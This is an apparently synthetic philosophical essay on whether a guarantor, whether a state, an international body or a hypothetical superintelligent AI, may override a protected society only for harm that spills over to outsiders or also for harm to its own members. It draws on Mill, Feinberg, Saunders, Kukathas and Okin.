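# Harm to Outsiders and Harm to Members: When May a Guarantor Override a Protected Society?

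## The question and the principle behind it

A protected domain is a society, together with its territory or resources, that a stronger power has promised to leave alone. That power, the guarantor, also enforces the promise. A guarantor can be a state, an international body or, in some proposals, a superintelligent AI. An override occurs when the guarantor forcibly interferes inside the domain despite the promise.

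Few people would want such a promise to hold whatever happened. Most would let the guarantor step in if a protected society were about to poison a river that its neighbours drink from. People disagree more when the victims live inside the society. Spillover harm is harm that a domain's conduct does to people or things outside it. Internal harm is harm that falls only on those inside, whoever inflicts it. The question is whether only spillover harm can justify an override, or whether internal harm can too, at least when it is bad enough. Under the spillover-only rule, only spillover harm can. One rival to this rule adds an atrocity exception, which also allows an override against extreme harm that some members force on others, such as massacre or enslavement.

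The spillover-only rule derives from a principle about individuals that John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). People often take this principle to forbid more than it does, so we should clarify it before asking whether a society is enough like a person for the principle to apply.

### Mill's principle

Mill was writing about the power society exercises over its members through law or public opinion. He held that "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over an unwilling adult "is to prevent harm to others". He added, "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

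The rule restricts only compulsion. Mill accepted arguing or pleading with a man who is ruining himself, and a guarantor could likewise send envoys and publish criticism without overriding the society. Mill excluded children from the rule, along with what he called backward states of society, where he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at improvement and achieved it. A guarantor that looked down on the society it protects could use the second exclusion to justify military intervention.

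Mill called conduct that concerns only the agent self-regarding. Commentators call the rest other-regarding, a term that, as Ten notes in *Mill on Liberty* (1980), Mill did not use. The pair is less tidy than it sounds, since plenty of acts affect the agent and other people at once. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill’s Harm Principle* (2016), would rather say "non-self-regarding", and the substance of his suggestion is easy to adopt whatever the label: conduct is self-regarding if it directly affects only the agent, and other-regarding if it directly affects anyone else, whatever it also does to the agent. (Mill also protected conduct that affects others only with their free consent, and Saunders would rebuild the whole principle on consent.)

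Much depends on the word "directly". A man who drinks himself to death grieves his family and deprives his employer of a worker. Mill knew this, so he limited the self-regarding to what affects the agent "directly, and in the first instance". His Victorian critic James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Saunders quotes, thought this distinction as hopeless as one between acts that happen in time and acts that happen in space. The problem is worse for societies. Ten million people can hardly do anything that has no effect beyond their border, so a guarantor that counted every effect, however slight, would always find some spillover.

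Stephen's objection is weaker than it seems, because the principle determines which reasons for interfering count, rather than which acts are exempt from interference. Ten reads it this way, and so does Saunders. Preventing harm to others always counts as a reason, but it never counts that the conduct is bad for the person, that it is immoral, or that the neighbours find it revolting. Ten was answering the judge Patrick Devlin, who had asked what sort of society it would be if half the population got drunk every night. Mill can grant that it would be a bad one, and can even let the law act, provided that it does so because of harm to others.

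Mill applies this principle to drink. He thinks the law should leave an ordinary drunkard alone but may punish a soldier or policeman who is drunk on duty. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he adds that if a man has been convicted of violence under the influence of drink, the law may penalise him merely for getting drunk again, since in someone whom drink makes violent, drinking "is a crime against others". So conduct that directly injures only the agent may still be stopped if stopping it is needed to protect someone else. Likewise, if a protected society buries toxic waste on its own land, the guarantor has no ground for an override while the waste stays put, but does have one if the groundwater runs under the border.

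This reading also gives no weight to dislike of a practice. Ten's example is pornography. If people say that it causes sexual crime, Mill wants to see the evidence, and if the evidence is thin, the majority's disgust cannot make up for it. On this view, a guarantor's strong dislike of the domain's customs likewise adds nothing to poor evidence of spillover.

Acting on a reason can be understood in more than one way. Edwards, in *Harm Principles* (2014), a paper about the criminal law, distinguishes several principles that share the name. A purposive version requires lawmakers to aim at preventing harm, an act-centred version requires the prohibited conduct to be harmful, and an instrumental version requires that the prohibition will probably prevent harm. An override can meet the first two requirements and fail the third. Suppose that a guarantor sincerely sets out to stop a dangerous laboratory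 from leaking, but its raid is likely to rupture the containment and leave outsiders worse off. Edwards reads Mill as holding the purposive version. For a guarantor, that version seems too weak by itself, since a powerful body can profess whatever purpose it likes. Anyone drafting the promise would also want proof that the domain's conduct endangers outsiders and that the override would make them safer.

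Interpreters of Mill also disagree about whether the harm must come from the person whom power restrains. Mill thought that society could compel people to give evidence in court or to save a life, although someone who refuses to rescue a drowning stranger did not put him in danger. David Brink's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, distinguishes between a principle that permits using power to stop people from harming others and a wider one that permits using it to prevent harm to others, whatever the source. Brink takes the rescue cases as evidence that Mill held the wider one. But Mark Tunick has argued that Mill would restrain only the proximate cause of a harm, citing Mill's evidence to a Royal Commission in 1870, in which Mill objected to laws that subjected prostitutes, but not their clients, to medical examination. Saunders, in *J.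 S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, replies that Mill was willing to see both examined and objected only to singling out the women.

For guarantors the difference could be large. A blameless society might have the only deposit of a mineral that the rest of the world needs for a vaccine. The wider principle could support seizing the mineral, but the spillover-only rule does not unless withholding it counts as doing harm, because spillover harm is harm that a domain does through its own conduct. In this respect the rule restricts a guarantor more than Mill's principle, on Brink's reading, restricts a society.

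### Ground, standing, necessity and proportionality

Harm to others can justify interference, but it does not always do so. For example, someone who wins a post in an overcrowded profession leaves the losers worse off, and Mill thought society was right to do nothing for them. He wrote in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* that once conduct damages other people's interests, society "has jurisdiction over it", and whether interfering would do any good is then open to discussion. Sometimes interfering would do no good, because the attempt at control would cause greater evils than it prevented.

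A guarantor therefore needs both a ground, meaning the kind of fact that can justify an override, and standing, meaning the right to be the one who acts. A massacre may be a good ground for intervention even if a particular neighbour that has an army and wants the territory has no standing to intervene. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the report of the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, treats the two separately. The Canadian government set up the commission after the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, asked for agreement on when intervention should occur, under whose authority, and how.

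Force is necessary only if no other means that would probably work is morally preferable, all things considered. This test is better than one that forbids force whenever anything else might work. As Edwards shows, a state could prevent some harm by sending people to a gulag, but that does not make an ordinary criminal law unnecessary. For a dangerous laboratory, the means to compare might range from resident inspectors and a paid shutdown to a quarantine or a raid.

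Proportionality compares the override with doing nothing, so even the least bad way of preventing a harm can still be too bad to use. Edwards points out that comparing the number of deaths does not settle whether an override is proportionate, because harm that officials do may weigh more than harm they merely allow, and intended harm may weigh more than a side effect. An override that killed 9,000 people to save 10,000 might therefore fail the test. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) reports wide agreement that force in war must be a proportionate means to a just cause, but considerable disagreement about the content of such criteria.

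The spillover-only rule is a claim about which grounds can justify an override. The quickest way to find out whether someone accepts it is to ask whether internal harm could justify an override by a guarantor with undoubted authority and no gentler option, if the override would succeed overnight and hurt nobody. People who answer no believe that internal harm is the wrong kind of reason. People who answer yes may still oppose actual interventions because invasions tend to go badly, but that objection is about proportionality. An intermediate position holds that a perfect guarantor could rightly act on internal harm, but that real guarantors judge other societies so poorly that the promise should rule it out as a ground. This is an argument for adopting the spillover-only rule, and it depends on how badly guarantors in fact judge.

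### Four test cases

We can compare the rules using four imaginary societies. Each society has 10 million members and a guarantor's promise, and 8 billion people live outside it.

- The laboratory society runs a research laboratory that might release a lethal pathogen.
- The slaveholding society enslaves a tenth of its members, a million people, behind a sealed border.
- The society without medicine refuses modern medicine.
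- The childless society has agreed to die out without heirs.

In the laboratory society, the spillover-only rule seems to provide grounds for an override, since an escaped pathogen would spread across the border. In principle, the release does not have to be certain. Brink notes that Mill required only a risk of harm, and suggests that the probability required should fall as the harm at stake grows. Suppose an escape would kill 1 percent of outsiders. That is 80 million deaths, eight times the population of the domain, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year means 80,000 expected deaths a year. But the rule does not set a minimum probability, and if the minimum were low enough, any hospital that stores blood samples would provide grounds for an override.

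Under the spillover-only rule, by contrast, the guarantor has no ground to override the slaveholding society, because all the harm falls on members. This would be true even if the slaves numbered nine million. The sealed border makes things worse because it removes exit, a member's real ability to leave and be received elsewhere. Mill's principle, applied among persons, gives the opposite result, since a slaveholder harms others and society may therefore stop him. The results differ only because the spillover-only rule counts people outside the domain as the "others", where Mill counts other individuals. The atrocity exception is meant for cases like this one.

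The case of the society without medicine also looks settled. Under the spillover-only rule, the guarantor must stay out whether the patients are adults who have freely refused treatment, adults whose elders forbid it, or children. Adults who freely refuse treatment suffer chosen harm, which is internal harm to which everyone harmed has freely consented. Elders who forbid treatment inflict imposed harm, which is internal harm that some members inflict on others without their consent. The rule treats the two alike because both stay within the society. Only infectious disease raises any doubt. Untreated leukaemia can't spread to outsiders, but a population of 10 million without vaccines could pass measles to its neighbours.

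The spillover-only rule leaves the childless society most in doubt, although it seems at first to be the easiest of the four cases. Everyone in the society agrees, nobody outside is attacked or infected, and the world eventually loses about one person in 800. But the descendants who will never exist are neither members nor outsiders in any ordinary sense, and it is unclear whether they can be harmed. Outsiders may lose a language and a way of life that they valued, which may or may not count as harm to them. If the agreement spread to all of humanity, there would be no human outsiders left, and the guarantor would need some other ground for an override or would have to let the species end.

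## Can a rule made for persons be applied to communities?

Mill wrote his principle for grown men and women, taken one at a time. To get from there to the spillover-only rule, someone has to argue by analogy, roughly like this:

1. Persons are sovereign over what concerns only themselves.
2. Communities are like persons in the relevant way, that is, in whatever makes persons sovereign.
3. So communities are sovereign over what concerns only themselves.

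If harm within a community concerns only that community, the rule for persons applies to communities too. A guarantor then has no more right to stop a society from harming itself than a neighbour has to throw away a drunkard's gin.

The claim about persons is Mill's own: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Some philosophers reject this, at least as an absolute. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, points out that intrusions on a person's self-rule vary in size. A seat-belt law takes away very little of it, while a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice takes away almost all. Arneson thinks it right to intrude when the intrusion is slight and the harm it averts is enormous, and he calls refusing on principle fanaticism. If he is right about persons, a community that resembled a person would not have absolute protection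 either. The argument's worse problem, which remains even if Mill was right, is that communities do not resemble persons in the way it needs.

### Mill on the Mormons of Utah

Mill discussed a real case of this kind in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. A mob had killed the founder of Mormonism, and hostile neighbours had expelled his followers, who settled in the Utah desert. Their polygamy outraged the British press. According to Mill, many people in Britain said openly that it would be right, though not convenient, to send an expedition to make the Mormons conform, and one writer proposed what he called a "civilizade" against them.

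Mill detested polygamy too. He called it "a direct infraction" of the principle of liberty, since it chained one half of the community and freed the other half from any reciprocal obligation. But he opposed the expedition. The wives had married as voluntarily as other women did, he argued. The world taught women that marriage was the one thing needful, so it was no wonder that many preferred being one of several wives to being no wife at all. The Mormons did not ask other countries to recognise their marriages. They had also withdrawn to a remote corner of the earth, which Mill believed they were the first to make habitable. (The Ute and the Shoshone, among others, had lived in the region long before.)

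He concluded that only a tyrant's principles could justify stopping them from living there under whatever laws they pleased, provided they committed no aggression against other nations and let anyone who disliked their ways leave. A few lines later he added the condition that those suffering under the laws had not asked other communities for help.

The ban on aggression fits the analogy best. It is Mill's principle applied to nations instead of persons, and it limits a community's sovereignty to its own affairs, as the spillover-only rule does. Mill did not count a bad example as aggression. To anyone who claimed to fear that barbarism might revive and conquer civilisation, he replied that a civilisation so easily beaten must already be degenerate, and the sooner it went the better. But if communities were like persons in every way that matters, he could have stopped at aggression, because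 his principle leaves alone anyone who does not harm others.

The condition that members be free to leave has no counterpart in the case of a person. It makes sense only because a community consists of people who have claims of their own, including claims against the community. It also distinguishes Mill's position from the spillover-only rule. That rule would protect the slaveholding society with a sealed border, but Mill's argument for leaving the Mormons alone would not, because the society's members are not free to leave.

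An appeal for help would likewise have to come from some members against others. Mill says only that he cannot accept an expedition without a plea, not that a plea would make one right. But if a plea makes any difference, the people who suffer can change what outsiders may do, whatever their rulers or the majority want. Bowen's *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* takes up the same issue. It starts with a third party who harms one individual to avert a threat to another, defends a requirement that the intended beneficiaries consent, and examines how that requirement bears on wars of humanitarian intervention. A guarantor that took this requirement seriously would need some way to hear from people inside the domain, because their silence proves very little when the border is sealed.

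Donner, in *Autonomy, Tradition, and the Enforcement of Morality*, thinks that Mill misjudged Utah because he looked at the Mormons from outside and at a distance. Mill complained that English society pressed people into a few moulds, and he generally distrusted uniformity, yet he did not find it odd that young Mormon women all apparently accepted polygamy. Donner suggests that from inside the community each of them could have been seen as an individual, and she doubts that their marriages were as voluntary as other women's even then. Picturing a settlement as a single person encourages this mistake, because it is then easy to suppose that the settlement has a single will.

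Mill's passage may not even support the sovereignty of communities. He complained that no community has a right to civilise another by force, and that people thousands of miles away had no part in the matter. That is an objection to Britain's standing to intervene, and it does not show that the wives' subjection was the wrong kind of ground for intervening. A guarantor that has taken on the job of protecting a society, perhaps with a treaty right to inspect it, has a closer connection to its members than Victorian newspaper readers had to wives in Utah.

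### Feinberg's comparison of persons and nations

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the comparison much more fully, but in the opposite direction. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) explained personal autonomy by modelling the person on the sovereign state. The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and its earliest recorded use in English, from 1623, is political. Feinberg thinks it plausible that people applied the idea to states first and to individuals later, which would make personal autonomy a political metaphor. If so, arguing from sovereign persons to sovereign communities risks being circular.

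Feinberg distinguishes sovereignty, a right that is whole and does not derive from anyone else's permission, from the partial autonomy that a state may grant to a region and later withdraw, such as home rule for Scotland. A protected domain falls somewhere between the two. It resembles a region with home rule because its freedom depends on a stronger power's promise, but the guarantor may not take back that promise whenever it likes. If the argument by analogy worked, it would show that the guarantor was acknowledging a right that the society already had.

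Feinberg also finds that "nation" and "person" are ambiguous in parallel ways. "Nation" can mean a people united by a common culture, or a state with jurisdiction over a territory. "Person" can mean a collection of memories, loyalties and preferences that form one self, or a bearer of rights and duties. Some have argued that a people needs its own state, and one might similarly argue that an integrated self needs its own rights. But Feinberg adds that most normal individuals are far better integrated than any national group. So if sovereignty depends on unity, persons have a stronger claim to it than nations do.

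Sovereignty also needs a territory. A nation's territory is its land and waters, while a person's covers the body, some breathing space around it (which Feinberg compares to offshore fishing rights), property, and the decisions that shape a life, such as whom to marry. Feinberg uses Mill's idea of the self-regarding to draw the boundary, and he tests it on a bachelor who works hard all day and drinks himself into a stupor every evening. The man could be stimulating the economy or improving himself instead, and his drinking saddens his colleagues and sets a bad example. Feinberg thinks these effects are too indirect to justify interference, and he says it would be preposterous for one nation to intervene in another on such grounds. The analogy is persuasive here, because a sluggish economy or a culture that depresses the neighbours does not justify invading a country.

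Sovereignty in this sense is all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat in territorial waters infringes it, as does a squadron of jets over the capital, though the boat's infringement is less serious. The intruding state cannot excuse the boat's entry as trivial and convenient, because only a state's own sovereignty can weigh against another's, as in self-defence. This is a problem for anyone who wants both communal sovereignty and an exception for atrocities, because if a society is sovereign over its own labour system, no number of slaves can justify overriding it.

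Feinberg advises liberals who do not mind seat-belt laws to draw the boundary of personal sovereignty around only the critical decisions of a life, rather than say that such laws invade sovereignty only a little. This suggests that whoever drafts a guarantor's promise could place the decision to keep slaves outside the society's sovereignty from the start. The guarantor would then not have to weigh that sovereignty against anything.

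### Where the comparison fails

Feinberg himself identifies a difference between persons and nations. States have sometimes chosen to exterminate part of their own population, much as a person might choose to have a limb removed. But the parts of a nation are persons with sovereign rights of their own, while the parts of a person are things like desires, values, organs and limbs. So a state may intervene in another state to save people from extermination, but nobody may interfere in a person's private affairs to protect the "rights" of an organ, because organs have none. The difference did not trouble Feinberg, because he was defending the sovereignty of persons, which it strengthens even as it weakens the sovereignty of nations. He was content to treat individuals as people had once treated nations, even if people stopped treating nations that way.

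The spillover-only rule depends on communities being like persons in the relevant way, and this difference shows that they are not. A man may ruin his own health because the person who decides is also the person who suffers. In the slaveholding society, at most nine million people decide and one million suffer. Some people are harming others, which is what Mill's principle allows society to prevent. The same is true of most of the harm that societies are said to do to themselves, as when soldiers fire on a crowd or elders forbid medicine that is usually needed by someone else.

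Mill had made a similar point about families. In *Applications*, the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he says that people should be free to act as they like in their own affairs, but not when they act for someone else and pretend that the other person's affairs are theirs. One would almost think, he writes, that a man's children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". He wanted the state to watch vigilantly over any power it lets one person hold over another, and he wanted wives to have the same rights and legal protection as everyone else. His complaint about fathers also applies to the argument by analogy, where a government takes the father's place. That complaint is hard to reconcile with Mill's patience over Utah, unless he objected there mainly to who would do the rescuing.

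A defender of the analogy might answer that a society with a parliament and courts is itself an agent, so whatever it does to its members it does to itself. Saunders considers the related idea that if you do something to me at my request, we may be acting together, and the act is then self-regarding for the pair of us. He accepts that this may sometimes be so, but he sees a significant difference between joining in an act and passively letting someone act on you. He adds that if "self-regarding" is only our label for whatever we protect, it cannot also be our reason for protecting it. His points apply even more strongly to societies. The slaves did not consent even passively, and a defender who calls everything inside a border self-regarding is assuming what they need to prove.

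Sometimes a society acts much like one person. Feinberg imagines that the Canadian Parliament, following its own constitution, votes unanimously to become the fifty-first American state, but military threats from the Soviet Union, among other pressures, prevent it. He thinks Canada could rightly complain that its autonomy had been violated, even though the coercion preserved its future independence. The complaint is convincing, but much of its appeal comes from the unanimous vote. If a tenth of Canadians had wanted to keep their country, joining the United States would have taken it from them against their will, and there is no such minority when one person signs away his own independence.

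The failure of the analogy removes one reason for staying out, but it does not mean that a guarantor may intervene whenever some members harm others. Almost every law leaves somebody worse off who did not agree to it, and a guarantor should not send troops over a rise in income tax. There are still the questions of whether an override is necessary and proportionate, and who has standing to carry it out.

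Those who still want to copy the rule for persons face another difficulty, because an exact copy would let the guarantor intervene more often than the spillover-only rule does. Feinberg protects a person's choices only if they are voluntary enough, and a choice based on a serious factual mistake may not be. Mill lets a bystander hold a man back from an unsafe bridge long enough to warn him. Arneson observes that nobody applies such a test to nations. A sovereign nation may base its economic policy on "dreams and delusions", and no one thinks the United States could therefore send troops into Mexico.

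Arneson uses this against Feinberg, arguing that if the state is the model, persons should be free to choose badly without first passing a test of voluntariness. But if the person is the model, a guarantor could halt a society whose leaders had misread the evidence, at least until the guarantor had explained their mistake. Supporters of the spillover-only rule would hardly want a guarantor to have that power, so they too rely on a protection for societies that does not come from the case of persons.

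### Whom may a guarantor protect?

Even if slaveholding counts as harm to others, we still need to know whether the guarantor may protect those others. Saunders (2022), in *Harm to What Others?*, distinguishes two versions of Mill's principle. The strong version limits interference to self-defence, so a society may protect its own members but not third parties. The weak version lets any society prevent non-consensual harm to anyone.

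Mill's writings give some support to both versions. He said that people may interfere with anyone's liberty only for "self-protection", and he described society as "the protector of all its members". His impatience with strangers who fretted about Utah also fits the strong version. But Saunders notes that elsewhere Mill endorsed humanitarian intervention abroad and laws against cruelty to animals, which protect beings outside the society that acts. Saunders takes this as a sign that Mill held only the weak version.

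The weak version has broad implications. In *‘Humane intervention’*, Cochrane and Cooke (2016) argue that outsiders could in principle be justified in using military force against a state to stop violations of animals' basic rights. They start from Simon Caney's theory of humanitarian intervention rather than from Mill, but anyone who accepts the weak version and counts animals among the possible victims of harm will find it hard to reject their conclusion.

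The strong version gives odd results because a guarantor, unlike a society, may have no members. If the guarantor is a state, its members are its citizens, so it could override the laboratory society to keep the pathogen from them, but not to save a third country. If it is an AI with no citizens, self-defence would let it protect only itself, and it would have no ground to act even if the escape were going to kill 80 million people. What an international body may do depends on who its members are. If they include the inhabitants of the domain, even the strong version lets it protect some of them from others, as a national government does.

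Delegation might repair the strong version. Each of the 8 billion outsiders has a right of self-defence and could appoint the guarantor to exercise it. The guarantor could then act for any outsider whom a domain's conduct endangered, as the spillover-only rule allows. But the million slaves also have a right to defend themselves against their masters. If they could appoint the guarantor too, it would have a ground for overriding the slaveholders. To avoid this result, a defender of the rule has to explain why people inside a domain cannot delegate this right when people outside it can. Perhaps the guarantor's promise rules out delegation by people inside, but the slaves are unlikely to have agreed to a promise not to rescue them.

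On the weak version, it makes no difference whether the guarantor has members. The guarantor would have grounds to intervene against the slaveholders and against elders who forbid their people medicine, but not against adults who freely refuse treatment. It also couldn't stop the childless society, in which everyone has agreed, unless descendants who will never exist can count as victims. The weak version goes well beyond the atrocity exception, because non-consensual harm need not be extreme. The guarantor would also have grounds to intervene in a society that let landlords cheat their tenants, and only the tests of necessity and proportionality would prevent it from doing so.

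Neither version yields the spillover-only rule by itself. The strong version gives a guarantor without members almost no grounds to act, while the weak version gives it grounds to act inside every society. The spillover-only rule has the guarantor protect everyone outside a society but no one inside it. That may be defensible as a bargain between societies or as a precaution against bad guarantors, but it is not simply Mill's principle applied to societies.

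### Self-rule without the analogy

The best reply on behalf of communities is that they may have a claim to self-rule that does not depend on being like persons. Mill argues in *Applications* that if an individual is free in matters that concern only himself, then any number of individuals are free to regulate by mutual agreement whatever concerns them jointly and nobody else. On this account, a group needs no will of its own, because its freedom is its members' freedom, exercised together. The childless society has a good claim of this sort, since all its members agreed.

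A society whose members disagree has a much weaker claim against interference. Mill saw no difficulty so long as everyone involved went on wanting the same thing, but people change their minds, and he would not hold them to every engagement. He thought the law was right not to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the seller gives up all future use of the liberty that was the reason for respecting his choice. He doubted that any contract, except those about money, should leave people no liberty at all to withdraw. And in a society of 10 million, most people never made an agreement but simply grew up under the rules. Mutual agreement therefore protects only the harm that members really choose, so a guarantor has to test whether they consented and whether they can leave.

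The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka's argument for protecting cultures does not require everyone's agreement. As Donner sets it out, people want to live by their own beliefs about what is worth doing, and they also need to be able to question those beliefs. They depend on a culture with a shared language, history and practices for both, because it gives them meaningful options. Taking away someone's culture denies them what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, one that people need whatever their way of life. An override that wrecked a society's institutions could therefore harm all its members, including the ones it was meant to save. Michael Walzer's defence of communal self-rule also starts from the common life that members share.

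Donner asks why the culture has to be the one a person was born into, and she worries that the options it offers can become a barrier. She recalls that until a few decades ago, a young woman in a Western democracy could supposedly hope to marry a doctor or a lawyer rather than become one, and quotas limited the admission of Jews to medical and law schools in Canada and the United States. Kymlicka thinks culture should help people question the practices around them and opt out of those that no longer seem worthwhile, so his reason for protecting a culture is weaker where it prevents this.

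A claim like Kymlicka's still explains why a guarantor should not impose its own idea of a good marriage or a good education on another society, and why there is a reason against even a well-meant override. But the claim depends on what the community does for the people in it. The nine million free members of the slaveholding society can use it to defend their language, their schools and most of their laws, but they cannot easily use it to defend slavery, because the society has taken away the choices of the million people it enslaves.

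## Harm a society chooses and harm it imposes on its members

Nobody asked the million slaves whether they agreed to slavery, and under the spillover-only rule their answer would make no difference. Saunders argues in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* that Mill should have allowed society to interfere only to prevent non-consensual harm, whoever suffers it, rather than only to prevent harm to others. Saunders has a single society and its own members in mind, but his version carries over to protected domains quite easily because we no longer have to decide who the "others" are.

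### From the border to consent

Mill exempted harm that other people freely agree to, such as a boxer's broken nose, so harm to others does not always justify interference.

Harm to oneself sometimes justifies interference, as in Mill's cases of the unsafe bridge and the contract of self-enslavement. Saunders explains both exceptions by a lack of consent. The man crossing the bridge doesn't know it is unsafe, so he hasn't agreed to fall into the river, and on Mill's view nobody can coherently agree to become a slave. (This explanation works better for the bridge than for the contract, since someone can understand slavery and still sign.) Consent therefore determines whether interference is justified, whether the harm falls on the agent or on somebody else, and Saunders concludes that Mill did not need the distinction between self and others.

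For a protected domain, the important line now runs between chosen harm and imposed harm. Harm that people do to themselves in ignorance is neither, and Saunders would allow interference with that too, at least for long enough to warn them. The four test cases come out like this:

| Case | Spillover-only rule | Consent version |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory society | Ground for an override | Ground, unless everyone at risk has agreed to the risk |
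| Slaveholding society | No ground | Ground |
| Society without medicine: adults who freely refuse | No ground | No ground |
| Society without medicine: adults whose elders forbid it | No ground | Ground |
| Society without medicine: children | No ground | Ground |
| Childless society | In doubt | No ground if everyone affected has agreed |

Some of these entries depend on what counts as consent. Saunders thinks it must be informed, which means roughly that people have the information a prudent decision-maker would want. An adult whose elders have told her that insulin is poison has not consented to die of diabetes, even if she refuses the insulin herself. He would also require better evidence of consent when the possible harm is greater. A guarantor might take people's word for it when they turn down a hay fever remedy, but ask for private interviews when they turn down insulin.

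The childless society is less innocent than it looks. Suppose that its youngest members were five when the adults made the agreement. Seventy-five years later they will be eighty, with nobody younger to grow their food or nurse them. If they were free to have children after all when they grew up, then they have chosen this as well. If the adults had them sterilised, the harm is imposed. (The people who would never exist because of the agreement are a separate problem, which arises again with human extinction.)

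A serious problem with the consent version is that somebody has to judge whether consent is genuine. Saunders puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. But he also says that when someone apparently agrees to a terrible harm, it is sometimes more reasonable to assume coercion or muddled thinking, and he would allow interference until we can find out. A guarantor that found a domain's customs repulsive could easily abuse this exception by claiming that no sane person could agree to live under them and sending in troops to investigate.

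### Can ten million people consent?

One person can consent by saying so, but it is less clear what counts as a society's consent. Taken strictly, Saunders's version requires the consent of everyone harmed. A monastery with a harsh rule can meet that requirement, but a large society almost never can. Suppose that each of 10 million people, independently of the rest, has a 99.9999 percent chance of agreeing to some practice. We should still expect ten refusals, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. Unanimity also wouldn't last. If the population is steady and everyone lives to eighty, 125,000 people are born each year, so even if every founder had signed an agreement, half the members forty years later would not have signed it.

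Real societies vote instead. Imagine that a domain of 10 million people votes on whether to use a cheap pesticide, and assume for simplicity that everyone votes. The pesticide would lower the price of food for everyone and kill 1,000 people a year, 900 of them among the half-million farm workers who spray it and 100 among the other 9.5 million people. Every farm worker votes against the pesticide and everybody else votes for it, so it wins with 95 percent of the vote.

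A farm worker's yearly risk of dying from the pesticide is 1 in 556, about 170 times the risk for everyone else, which is 1 in 95,000. The people who voted yes were an overwhelming majority, but they suffer only a tenth of the deaths. The other 900 deaths are imposed on people who did not consent.

Suppose instead that 5 percent of the farm workers and 5 percent of everyone else vote no. The pesticide again wins with 95 percent and kills 1,000 people a year, but only about 50 of them will have voted against it. A guarantor that knew only the result could not tell these two societies apart. It would need to know how the farm workers voted. A secret ballot hides this, but results by district or a survey of farm workers would help.

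A defender of majority rule can reply that the workers agreed to settle things by voting, and so agreed to lose sometimes. Saunders mentions a difficulty that the philosopher Onora O'Neill raised for this kind of inference: a person can consent to one thing without consenting to what it causes or entails. Saunders suggests that perhaps, for Mill, consent extends only to the consequences people know about. Someone who agreed to be bound by votes on road tolls and school holidays may never have imagined a vote to poison him. The reply is more convincing if the workers win on other issues, and very weak if the same half-million people lose every time.

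The majority could also try to buy the consent it lacks. If each of its 9.5 million members paid 100 dollars a year, it could offer each farm worker 1,900 dollars a year. Workers who freely took the money would have chosen the risk. If most of them refused, the guarantor would learn more from that than from the vote.

Even where opposition is evenly spread, 25,000 farm workers are spraying against their will. Saunders would rather help them in a targeted way, for example by finding them other work. If nobody can tell the willing from the unwilling, he would let society ban the practice for everyone, provided the harm prevented is large enough to justify the loss of liberty.

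### Leaving as evidence

John Locke thought, roughly, that people consent to a society's rules by staying in it. David Hume replied in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract" that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

Staying shows only that a person expects to lose more by leaving. Suppose a farm worker would lose the equivalent of ten years' income by leaving, counting her house, the journey and the loss of her family. She will stay through any harm she considers smaller than that loss. If she would lose only a week's income, her staying suggests that the pesticide does her little harm, or that the rest of her life there makes up for it. A lack of emigrants is therefore good evidence of consent when people would lose little by leaving, but nearly worthless when they would lose a lot.

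A society often sets the terms on which its members can leave. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada refused two expelled Hutterites a share of their colony's assets. Hutterites hold property in common, so anyone considering leaving on those terms must expect to start again with nothing. A guarantor that wanted to treat staying as evidence would have to set the terms of exit itself. It would have to ensure that people could take their children and a fair share of property with them, that nobody punished the relatives they left behind, and that some other society would let them in.

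The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies heavily on exit. In his book *The Liberal Archipelago*, as Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains, minority groups get no special rights, but they may run themselves illiberally, and members who don't like it can leave. (Scott Alexander's imaginary Archipelago also depends on a guaranteed right to leave.)

Kukathas defends tolerance partly because he distrusts those who would interfere. *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (1997) argues that state intervention has historically not been benign, and that modern states try to standardise their populations so that officials can count and manage them. Kukathas also thinks that groups are often shifting political alliances, and that when a state officially recognises a group, it ties the members to the views of the group's dominant elite. When some Ngarrindjeri women in South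 Australia disputed politically sensitive claims about their own culture, the Aboriginal political elite and its supporters opposed them. Kukathas thinks the fundamental question of politics is who should have authority, and that a theory of the values a society should live by is little help in answering it.

He does not require members to choose their way of life, either. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin quotes an earlier paper in which his test is whether the people taking part are "prepared to acquiesce in it". Acquiescence is a weaker standard than consent, since people can acquiesce in something they hate.

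Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, thinks that Kukathas forgets his own warning that the interests of elites and masses may differ, and that the masses may rightly suspect those who claim to represent them. He gives this warning when he argues against special group rights, and she asks why it no longer worries him when he argues for leaving groups alone. Some women may acquiesce because they have no power, or because they have learned practically from birth that they are inferior.

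Kukathas and Okin disagree most clearly over forced marriage among immigrants. Kukathas thinks that if a young woman appeals to the state, it should annul the marriage, and that her community has no right to expect the wider society to enforce the community's norms against her. Okin answers that this view lets parents force a daughter to marry if they can get away with it, and that families have many ways to stop a daughter from appealing. She describes a 1996 case in which an Iraqi immigrant in the American Midwest had married his daughters, aged thirteen and fourteen, to two of his friends in their late twenties. When one of the girls ran away, he asked the police to find her, and to his great surprise they arrested him and both husbands. Okin thinks that if he had not gone to the police, the marriages would very likely never have become public.

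If Okin is right, the people a practice harms most are often the least able to leave. She returned to the subject in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), which examines whether women's rights of exit are realistic. Some of the evidence in her earlier paper comes from Laurie Olsen's study of immigrants at a Californian high school, where young men tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, while young women felt they had to make considerable sacrifices to find a way between them. But the pattern has exceptions. In Israel's Ultra-Orthodox schools, boys learn almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic, while girls get a broader education because they will have to support husbands who study the Torah. Their schooling prepares the girls better to leave, although Okin thinks the community treats them worse.

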